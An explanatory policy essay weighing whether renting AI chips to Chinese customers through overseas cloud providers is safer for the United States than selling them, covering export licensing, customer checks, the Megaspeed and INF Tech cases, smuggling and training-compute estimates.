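# Renting AI chips through the cloud or selling them outright: which is safer

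## The choice between selling and renting, and the case for renting

AI chips are processors built for the vast amounts of arithmetic that AI models need. The best known are the American company Nvidia's H100 and H200, from its Hopper generation, and its newer B200, from its Blackwell generation. Since 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China through export controls, which require companies to get a government licence before sending listed items abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides whether to grant the licences. For most of that time, the controls covered the chips themselves but largely not their use over the internet, so a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could rent one in another country. Some analysts, including Lennart Heim, think renting is safer for the United States because a provider can monitor a renter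 and cut off its access, while nobody can recall a chip after it is sold.

### One thousand chips, sold or rented

A company in China that wants 1,000 H100s could buy or rent them. If it buys them, the seller gets a licence and ships the chips, and the buyer runs them in its own data centre until they wear out. If it rents them, a cloud provider runs the chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia, and the customer sends its programs and data over the network and pays by the chip-hour. US rules and bills call this remote access, and the industry calls it infrastructure as a service (IaaS).

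A customer can do the same work, training and inference, on rented or purchased chips. Training produces a model's weights, which are a file of numbers. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on any suitable chips, wherever it was trained.

A thousand chips make a useful cluster, though a small one by the standards of the leading laboratories. Heim and Egan (2023) estimated in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in a US executive order of that year, would need at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days and cost at least $350 million at $5 per chip-hour. On the same assumptions, that run would take nearly eight years on 1,000 chips, and renting them would cost about $44 million a year.

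US regulators grade a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. TPP does not include memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads and writes its memory, and Nvidia made use of that omission.

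### What Nvidia has been free to sell

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, to fit just under the limits that BIS set in 2023. Heim said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a podcast of August 2025, that the chip had about a seventh of the H100's computing speed but four terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, more than the H100 or any Chinese chip offered. Speed matters most for training and bandwidth for inference, so the H20 was mediocre for making models but very good for running them, especially models that generate long chains of reasoning before they answer. The Trump administration stopped its sale in April 2025, then allowed it again in August in return for 15% of the revenue, down from the 20% that Trump said he had first asked for.

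In December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, whose computing speed had not been cut as the H20's had. The government's share rose to 25%, this time as a tariff on the chips when they enter the United States from Taiwan, where they are made, on their way to China. In January 2026 a BIS rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applicants who meet extra security requirements.

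BIS approved chips much faster than they were delivered. By 11 May 2026 it had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to a congressional report (summarised in Huamani and Rugaber, 2026, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*). Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's 75,000, and the Pentagon has identified both as having ties to the Chinese military. Yet in July the Commerce Department's Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach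 China under case-by-case import licenses*). Chips that are Chinese-owned but kept abroad fall somewhere between the two transactions above.

Beijing caused much of the delay. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026) reported that around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several large Chinese internet companies had by then obtained about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping any. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Six days later the board reinstated Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for months for the H200 licences and had resigned earlier in the month. *Jensen Huang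 reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reported that Trump had called for his return.

At the start of December 2026 the licensing policy is still in force, but there is little to license because of Kress's halt. Huang's return may change that. It has intensified the argument in Washington over China's access to chips (Reuters, *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China’s chip access*, 2026).

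### The case for renting

Heim and Janet Egan, then a student at Harvard, wrote their 2023 paper as a formal comment to BIS. The bureau had just tightened its chip rules and had asked the public how it should deal with access through cloud providers. The two set physical chips beside cloud access and graded how much control each leaves to the United States:

| What the US may want to control | Chips sold abroad | Cloud access |
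|---|---|---|
| Which country gets the technology | Yes, but only at the first export | Yes, given sufficient checks on users |
| Who uses it | Limited to the first sale | Possible, with continuing identity checks |
| What they use it for | None at this stage | Possible, from the volume of use |
| Changing or stopping the use later | None at this stage | High |

The words "at this stage" allow for control mechanisms built into the chips, which were still a research topic. The two entries that read "possible" matter as much as the one that reads "high", because they depend on a scheme of customer checks that Heim and Egan were asking the government to create.

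They were also answering a narrower question than the later slogan suggests. BIS wanted to know whether to restrict renting, and they advised it to bar listed entities from very large amounts of compute, monitor the rest, and hold off on a blanket ban on China. They thought a ban would reduce American providers' market share, push China towards its own chips and send customers to countries with looser rules. CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, from a Georgetown University research centre, gave similar advice and said that the October 2023 rule already covered the more worrying route, Chinese cloud companies' own data centres abroad.

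RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) appeared on 15 August, days after Trump announced the 15% arrangement for H20 chips. It recast the 2023 comparison as a policy of offering China cloud access instead of chips. *Sharper* (2025), a digest from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists it among three commentaries by a group of five analysts that includes Heim and Egan. The earlier comment and the RAND commentary together rest the case for renting on six premises, some stronger than others.

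The first difference between selling and renting is who keeps the chips, and the other differences depend on it. RAND's commentary describes sold chips as "gone forever", and outsiders can't see who uses the data centres they go to, or for what. Heim and Egan thought a few exported chips hardly matter, but worried that a buyer could pool many small purchases into a cluster of military value. A provider that keeps the chips builds the cluster itself, so it knows how big the cluster is. This gives the United States control only as far as American law binds the provider, and Heim and Egan warned that US cloud companies might respond to strict rules by moving their overseas data centres into foreign ownership.

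The second premise, that the provider can see how customers use the chips, is easy to overstate. Providers record chip-hours and chip types for billing, and they know what kind of cluster each customer ordered. They do not normally look at customers' code or data, and some sell "confidential" computing that makes looking technically impossible.

The ability to end access is the strongest of the six. In 2023 it justified waiting to impose restrictions, because the government could cut off access quickly if a serious danger appeared and lost little by allowing it until then. That reasoning depended on Heim and Egan's judgement that the models of the time had not yet shown national security risks that would warrant strong restrictions. Their example of an expensive model was GPT-4, with an estimated training cost of $50 million. Renters can still be cut off, but whether it is safe to wait needs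 to be reassessed for the models of 2026.

Rented chips are harder to resell because the customer can't ship them to someone else. But a customer can still share its login or rent through a front company, so whether diversion becomes "significantly harder", as RAND claims, depends on how well the provider checks who is using the chips.

RAND's commentary also treats every rental renewal as a chance to bargain, whereas an owner replaces chips only every three to four years. Renewals give leverage only while the renter has no better alternative. Sellers have some similar leverage because they can withhold the next shipment, as Nvidia did in November, but they have none over the H200s that Chinese companies had already received.

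Finally, renting lets American firms earn twice, because Nvidia sells the chip to a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, which then collects rent on it. The rent adds to American income only if the provider is American and the chips would otherwise have stood idle. When chips are scarce, a Chinese customer mostly takes the place of another paying customer.

By August 2025, Heim opposed sales more firmly. On ChinaTalk he called the April ban on the H20 a big success and said that the chip "should not be sold". He added that if he could ask for one thing, it would be a smaller quantity. This is compatible with his 2023 comment, which defended access that someone could switch off, not the sale of chips. But he also remarked that ByteDance was building "tons of clusters in Malaysia", where it could buy whatever chips it wanted. Chips that a Chinese company owns abroad have none of the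 safeguards that the case for renting depends on. He made these remarks before the H200 decision.

### The case for selling, and the reply to it

Nvidia and the administration begin their case for selling with market share. Huang told an interviewer in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Administration officials hold that H200 sales enlarge the American share, while keeping the newest chips at home preserves the lead in hardware. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) sets out the officials' position and then criticises it.

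Advocates of selling also argue that sales make China dependent on American technology. Developers who work on Nvidia chips write for its programming platform, CUDA, and find it difficult to switch. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has spoken of getting China "addicted" to American technology. The advocates' last argument is that if American chips vanish from the market, Chinese buyers must fund Chinese ones. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that cutting off supply speeds up the growth of China's own chip industry and eventually weakens American leadership.

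Advocates of renting reply that cloud access delivers nearly all of these benefits and adds control. This is convincing on revenue and software. An engineer in Shanghai who rents Nvidia chips in Johor writes the same CUDA code as one who owns them, and the money still reaches American firms if an American company runs the data centre. The argument is less convincing for buyers such as Alibaba and Tencent, which are cloud providers themselves and would be renting from competitors. Distance also matters. Heim and Egan themselves noted that network delays and laws on where data may be kept draw customers to nearby data centres.

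Events since 2025 weaken the argument that either selling or renting chips to China slows its switch to domestic ones. Beijing has told data centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, and it held up H200 imports that its own companies wanted. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reports that H200 sales ease China's shortage of compute in the short term but do not appear to alter its drive for home-made chips, as CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) had predicted. If Chinese policy sets the pace of the switch, selling does little to slow it. Renting does little either, so its supporters cannot count a slower switch among the benefits of selling that renting also provides.

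Quantity is a better guide to what is at stake. Heim compared Lutnick's figure of 200,000 Huawei AI chips for 2025 with projected sales of a million H20s, five times as many. After the H200 decision, Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued more generally that how many chips China can amass matters far more than which ones it can buy.

### Selling, renting or refusing both

The United States can refuse both to rent and to sell AI chips, though much of the debate assumes it must choose one. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* (2025) calls for a ban on all sales of advanced AI chips to China. To restrict renting, the House has again passed a bill that would bring remote access under export controls. Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the bill as popular with China hawks and unwelcome to industry groups and some foreign governments.

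Selling the 1,000 chips gives the buyer 3,000 to 4,000 chip-years of compute if they are replaced after three to four years, and all of it is committed on the day they ship. Renting them out for a year commits only 1,000 chip-years, after which someone decides whether to renew. If the rental is renewed every year, the customer ends up with as much compute as the buyer. Renting is therefore safer only because it can be stopped and because of what the provider learns in the meantime, and this advantage is small if nobody is prepared to stop the rental or act on what the provider learns.

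Renting looks less safe when compared with refusing the customer, because each year of rental supplies 1,000 chip-years that the customer might otherwise have gone without. Whether the customer would have gone without them is disputed, since a refused customer can turn to a provider in a less regulated country, to Huawei or to smugglers. Renting is safer than refusal only if those substitutes would supply nearly as much compute with less oversight. Showing that renting is safer than selling doesn't establish this.

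American policy in late 2026 doesn't fit neatly into any of the three options. A few days after the administration moved to block China's remote access to the newest chips, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that this access "has been curtailed" and that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions. On paper, the policy is to sell older chips under licence and restrict the renting of the newest, which is close to the reverse of what RAND's commentary recommended.

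## Checking who the customer is and what the chips are used for

The United States learns more from renting than from selling only if the provider knows who its customer is and notices what the customer does. Heim and Egan's comparison depends on customer checks that they proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Cloud providers would verify who their large customers are, keep records and report risky customers, as banks already do. The checks would apply above a compute threshold, which regulators would adjust over time.

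### What US law has required

For years, the law gave cloud providers little reason to check who their customers were or what they used the chips for. BIS treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, as CSET explained in 2023, and providers had no duty to record where their customers were or which chips they could use. The only controls that might have applied limit what "US persons" may knowingly support abroad. Even if BIS had extended them to the cloud, a provider would have been liable only if BIS later discovered that it had known it was serving China, so asking customers fewer questions would have reduced its legal risk.

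In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers and their foreign resellers to check their customers and report to the government. Rapa and Evans (2024), in *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule*, describe the proposal's aim as stopping malicious cyber activity, not controlling access to chips. Two years later Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, still described effective checks as something future limits on remote access would need. The remote access rule introduced those limits in November. It covers data centres that serve companies headquartered in China, so to comply, a provider has to find out where its customers are headquartered.

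### Identity, ownership and payment

The simplest check compares a customer's registered name with the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. A new shell company passes because its name isn't on the list. Even a real subsidiary can have a name that doesn't reveal its parent company. Apex Enterprise Solutions, which dates from July 2023, looks on paper like any other Singapore firm. *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026) reports that its registered address is in a building Alibaba leases and that Alibaba Group owns it through a Cayman Islands holding company.

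Tracing a buyer's owners is the obvious way to counter shell companies, and chip exporters already have to do it. BIS's licence requirement applies to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operate. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) therefore advises that exporters need to work out who ultimately owns each buyer. In September 2025, BIS also extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company in which listed entities together own at least 50%. A notice by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) then suspended that rule until 9 November 2026, during a trade truce with Beijing.

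Owners can get around a fixed ownership threshold by staying just below it. BIS anticipated this by treating a significant minority stake as a red flag that requires the exporter to investigate further, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). But even specialists can fail to establish who owns a company, and a cloud provider's sales staff are unlikely to do better. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined the ownership of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and concluded only that its ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

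Payment can reveal a customer that the paperwork hides, because someone has to supply the money. Small specialised cloud providers usually wait for a guaranteed customer before they buy Nvidia chips. Apex paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in advance in June 2024, and journalists could still find traces of the deal in corporate records more than two years later. Payment checks fail when a reseller buys chip-hours in bulk and pays from its own account, because the provider sees an ordinary corporate client. The 2024 proposal would have addressed this by making resellers run the same checks, but it covered only resellers of American providers.

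### Location, size and repeat checks

Location is easy to fake. A virtual private network hides where a user is by routing the connection through another country, and a Chinese company can also have its Singapore office place the order. Checks should therefore rely less on location. CSET's 2023 analysis was about users in China, but the 2026 rules apply to companies headquartered there, so a false location helps a customer little unless the customer also hides who owns it. Location still has some use as a warning sign, such as when a customer claims to be Indonesian but logs in mostly from Shanghai.

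Checks based on order size spare the great majority of customers, who will never rent enough to matter. Tan suggests compliance audits for renters above a compute threshold, starting with companies on the Entity List and their affiliates. A customer can stay under the threshold by spreading its work over several providers, none of which can detect this alone because each sees only its own part. Providers could share their customer records, or report large orders to a government office that adds them up, but the total will be right only if somebody has already traced the orders to the same owner. Splitting the work slows a single large training run, because the chips must constantly exchange results and the links between sites are slower than those inside a data centre, but it has almost no effect on inference or on a hundred small experiments.

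Companies also change hands, so a check on a customer may be out of date within months. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of South-East Asia's new capacity under contracts of five to seven years. A provider that checks only at signing could end up relying on information that is years old. It can repeat the check when ownership changes or usage jumps. Renting has an advantage here because a provider bills its customer every month, while a seller may never hear from the buyer again.

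The provider does most of the checking, and the customers it checks are the ones paying it. Tan warns that the cost of these checks may lead some foreign-owned data centres to buy fewer American chips and more Chinese ones. Few Chinese chips are available for export now, so this risk lies mostly in later years.

### What a provider can see without reading the customer's data

Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers could learn how much compute a job has used and what type of job it is, such as large-scale training or inference. They argued that providers could do this from information they largely already have, without opening anything confidential.

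Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, so a customer can't hide how many it uses. From that number, the provider can calculate the most computing the customer could have done. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days uses 720,000 chip-hours. At about 1,000 trillion operations per second per chip, that is at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a fortieth of the 2023 reporting threshold of 10²⁶. The actual total is lower because real jobs run below a chip's top speed.

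The provider has to judge the type of job from patterns in power use and network traffic. A large training run keeps a big block of chips busy for weeks. The chips exchange a lot of data with one another and little with the outside world, and their power use rises and falls together. When a company serves a finished model to the public, smaller groups of chips work independently, demand varies with the time of day, and requests and answers flow in and out constantly. Electricity meters and network counters record these differences, so nobody has to read the customer's code.

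The usage patterns of training and inference are less distinct than they used to be. A developer may run a model around the clock to write training material for another model, which is inference with hardly any outside traffic. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the developer adjusts it based on the results, so one job combines inference and training. A customer that expects scrutiny could also disguise its pattern, though this would waste some compute. Heim and Egan's table relied on the volume of use, which is good evidence of scale but very poor evidence of purpose, because metering can't distinguish a model that translates novels from one that picks targets.

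Except where customers use confidential computing, providers could learn more by inspecting what customers run. Tan reports that providers generally say they don't, partly to protect customers' privacy. US law also generally bars companies from disclosing customers' content or records to the government, so a provider that reports a suspicion takes a legal risk, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026). The bill, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would let providers tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. Its co-sponsor John Moolenaar said that it would require providers to verify their users' identity, but the same announcement describes only voluntary reporting. Voluntary reporting would help a provider that has noticed misuse and wants to report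 it, but it wouldn't affect one that hasn't looked or would rather keep the customer.

### INF Tech, a customer with nothing to hide

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using around 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tan writes that it was training AI systems for finance and science. INF Tech used the chips over the network and did not receive the hardware. This arrangement was legal. Even if the data centre had learned from a perfect identity check that its customer was a Chinese company, no US rule would have required it to act on this.

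The data centre could also have measured how much compute INF Tech used and made a fair guess at whether the company was training models, but it could not have confirmed from those measurements that the work was for finance and science.

Since November 2026, the customer's identity has mattered under the remote access rule. The rule requires a licence above 12 million units of aggregate TPP, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. About 750 H100s would reach that threshold. If INF Tech's chips each have roughly the B200's TPP of 36,000, its cluster totals about 83 million, nearly seven times the threshold.

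Other Chinese customers were just as open. Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Reporters and analysts easily identified customers like these, who had no legal reason to disguise themselves. Customers now do have a reason, so these cases are weak evidence of how well checks will work.

### Megaspeed, a provider under suspicion

With Megaspeed, the doubts are about the provider. C4ADS puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion between 2022 and 2025 and cites press reports that it was the largest such importer in South-East Asia. Apex, Alibaba's Singapore unit, signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024 and made an advance payment that June. Customs records show Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia chips starting within a week of the payment. Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex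 over its Megaspeed ties*, takes these details from Bloomberg, which also quotes a person close to Alibaba as saying the payment was a deposit on rented computing power.

On that account, Megaspeed was an ordinary provider with a large Chinese customer. In October 2025, The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported that Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve customers in China remotely, which was "not necessarily illegal". US officials were also looking into the more serious possibility that Megaspeed had physically sent some of the chips to China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* reported that officials had noticed a mismatch between Megaspeed's imports and the capacity of its disclosed data centres. A mismatch could also mean undisclosed sites or chips still in storage. In a letter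 to the commerce secretary, Senator Tom Cotton (2025) called it a case of diversion through "shell companies and subsidiaries" and described Megaspeed as a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government.

The official record covers less than the senator's letter. In a joint statement with Commerce, the Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce had begun investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed, five related companies and Apex to the Entity List because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026)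 points out that BIS did not say in the listing that any diversion took place, and found no report of criminal charges.

Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will contest the listing. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Singapore's police are investigating suspected breaches of the country's own laws, Cherney reported for Reuters. The prime minister said after the listing that the investigation would continue, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

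Whatever the investigators conclude, the case shows a weakness in the argument for renting. Renting from a foreign-owned data centre in a third country begins with a sale, because someone must first export the chips to the provider. The provider can then ship them on like any other buyer. Know-your-customer checks are no defence if the company responsible for them is diverting the chips. Investigators have to count chips and compare imports with floor space and power supply, and in this case the listing came about two years after the investigation began. The risk of diversion is much smaller when an American company runs its own data centre under American law, the arrangement that best fits Heim and Egan's argument.

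### Chips that disappear after a sale

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers take to China. C4ADS found public records of Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says these figures almost certainly understate the problem. Under the Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors. If the allegations are right, that is more than a hundred times the value C4ADS could document.

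The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced the indictment of three people who allegedly conspired to send servers assembled in the United States to China. Tom's Hardware describes other schemes in which smugglers removed the chips from servers after an inspection, so passing one inspection is little evidence that the chips are still there a month later. Manufacturers have also had trouble tracking servers after they are sold. Nvidia asked Dell and Super Micro, which build servers around its chips, to check whether customers in South-East Asia still had the machines they had bought, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025).

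An honest cloud provider doesn't need such visits to know where its chips are, because it runs them every day. This is renting's clearest advantage for monitoring, but it applies to the hardware and not to the user. An inspector who finds an empty rack knows that something is wrong, whereas a front company's rented cluster looks the same as anyone else's. BIS would have to police both, and Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that BIS is already overstretched by hardware alone.

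### What intelligence agencies could learn

Some defenders of cloud access value it as a source of intelligence. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. If a Chinese developer trains its models on an American provider's chips, the government may therefore learn how capable the models are and how fast they are improving, which it would not learn if the developer used its own chips.

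Chinese developers can see this too. Tan thinks they probably prefer third-country data centres because the US government has more power to collect intelligence inside the United States. There is little evidence about their motives, but Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on chips in South-East Asia, which fits Tan's explanation. It also matters who runs the data centre. The Information has reported that Google, Microsoft and many smaller providers, some of them European or Asian, offered Chinese companies Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A customer worried about American surveillance can choose a European or Asian provider, so the developers that US agencies would most like to watch are the most likely to be out of their view.

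That could change if only foreign data centres were restricted, which Tan expects would encourage Chinese companies to rent chips inside the United States instead. American agencies might then learn more about these companies, but only by letting them use the chips.

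## Training, inference and model weights: what remains after access ends

A provider that learns something alarming about a customer can end that customer's access to the chips. How much the customer loses depends on whether it was training a model or running one. Training produces a file that the customer can take away, whereas inference needs chips for as long as the service runs.

### What a customer loses when access ends

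A trained model's weights are a large file, but they are easy to move. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in under 40 minutes. A provider that revokes a customer's access the day after a training run ends therefore does not get back the weights the customer has already copied.

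Revoking access in the middle of a training run achieves a little more. Developers regularly save copies of the unfinished weights because chips in large clusters often fail. A customer that stores these copies elsewhere loses only the work done since the last copy and the time it takes to find other chips. If it can't find any, it is left with a partly trained model.

Revoking access is therefore most useful before a training run begins, though revoking it later can still prevent the next run. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a developer that can't train a successor soon falls behind, even though its existing model works as well as before.

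An inference service stops when its chips do, and the customer needs replacements to restart it. Last summer, Moonshot suspended new consumer subscriptions three days after announcing K3 because requests were close to the limit of its capacity (Liu and Zhang, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions*). A company with so little spare capacity would suffer badly if it lost rented chips. But Moonshot made K3's weights public on 26 July (*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, 2026), and anyone with enough chips can now run the model, so revocation could shut down Moonshot's own service but not K3.

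Selling chips gives China a military capacity that renting doesn't, because some military uses need physical access to the chips. Tan gives autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions as examples, but says that the cloud is more than sufficient for training frontier models and analysing intelligence. An army would also be unwise to depend in wartime on a data centre that its enemy can switch off.

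A military contractor could, however, train a model on rented chips and move the weights to a much smaller number of chips that it owns. To avoid uploading secret data to a foreign data centre, it could train the model on that data at home in a final, shorter round. A ban on sales limits how much military inference China can run, but it does less to limit how good the models are.

### How large a model a rented cluster can train

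To estimate the compute in a training run, multiply the number of chips by their speed, their utilisation and the length of the run in seconds. A B200's TPP of 36,000 corresponds to 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed that the chips achieve in practice, since they spend much of their time waiting for data, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for a well-run job. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. If INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia are B200s, a 90-day run gives:

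2,300 × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations

Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan would reach about 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order. Developers that train partly with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, could reach up to double these totals.

Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the most of any training run that Epoch AI knows of. The table compares that run with the two clusters and the 1,000 H100s from the earlier example. The last column shows how many people each cluster could serve at once if it ran a finished model instead of training one.

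| Cluster | Operations in 90 days | Time to match Grok 4's training | Simultaneous users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 3 × 10²⁴ | 40 years | 800 to 30,000 |
| 2,300 B200s | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 years | 4,000 to 160,000 |
| 15,000 B200s | 10²⁶ | 14 months | 26,000 to 1 million |

The user numbers in the table are rough. Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per second running a model like Kimi K2.6, a predecessor of K3. The range is wide because long requests take much more computation than short ones. Each cluster's user number is its proportional share of that output divided by 33 tokens per second per user, about the speed at which Moonshot served K3. The shares are based on a world stock equal in computing power to 20 million H100s. K3 is bigger than K2.6, so the same chips would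 serve fewer people with it.

Even Tencent's cluster falls well short of the compute used to train frontier models. According to Epoch AI, the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations was Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. If training compute has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest runs of mid-2026 used around 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, about 24 times what Tencent's chips could do in 90 days.

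Tan similarly argues that INF Tech has enough chips to fine-tune frontier models but orders of magnitude too few to train new ones. This is true of the largest training runs, but useful models need much less compute. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) plans about 70 days on 512 B200s for the main training run of a South Korean model with 688 billion parameters. INF Tech's cluster could do the same work in 16 days. Even 333 B200s, the most that fit under the remote access rule's licence threshold, could do it in about 108 days.

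K3 is a harder test because it was close to the frontier when it came out. It ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one benchmark of agentic office work, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). It uses 104 billion of its parameters for each token, and training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. Assuming Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the main run took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, or 105 days on 2,300 B200s. Moonshot would have needed more compute for experiments and reinforcement learning, possibly a lot more. Even so, a Chinese company doesn't need a cluster as large as American ones to do the main training run of a very strong model, so a rule that only catches runs above 10²⁶ operations could miss it.

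### Models that Chinese companies trained on rented chips

Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models on rented chips, mainly in South-East Asia, which is the best evidence that renting supports strong models. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer, and the largest cluster the two share, also in South-East Asia, may grow to the equivalent of about 250,000 B300s, a newer Blackwell chip. A cluster that size could match Grok 4's training run in less than a month. But ByteDance also owns clusters in Malaysia, and no cloud provider can cut off its access to those.

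Tencent's Japanese deal is evidence of how much computing power a Chinese company could rent, but it doesn't show what Tencent trained. Tan also counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries, though they may not have obtained it.

The K3 case is less clear. On 22 July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with GB300s, which are built around the B300, and of using more GB300s in Thailand, probably for training. He said this broke US export rules (Stan, *White House*, 2026). Nvidia and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Kratsios also said Moonshot had copied abilities from Claude Fable 5 through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. He presented no evidence that K3 contained Fable's outputs, and researchers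 disagreed about whether Fable had come out early enough for Moonshot to use it (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). Other researchers pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

Kratsios's accusation combined buying GB300 servers without a licence, which would break the export rules, with renting chips in Thailand, which was legal at the time (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). He had not coordinated his post with the Commerce Department. A few days later, BIS's enforcement arm began listing the countries where Chinese companies use Nvidia chips remotely and the countries with black markets in the chips.

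Nobody has shown publicly how much of K3's training took place on the Thai chips. If the estimate of a few thousand chips is about right, the rented chips, the acquired servers or a mixture of the two could have been enough. K3 is therefore weak evidence about renting in particular, but better evidence that closing one route achieves little while the other stays open.

Since K3's release, Moonshot seems to have looked for chips mostly to run its models. In early November it was reportedly seeking remote access to Nvidia chips in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). It mainly wanted capacity for inference but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. The United States would have the most leverage over Moonshot through inference, provided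 the European companies complied with an American order.

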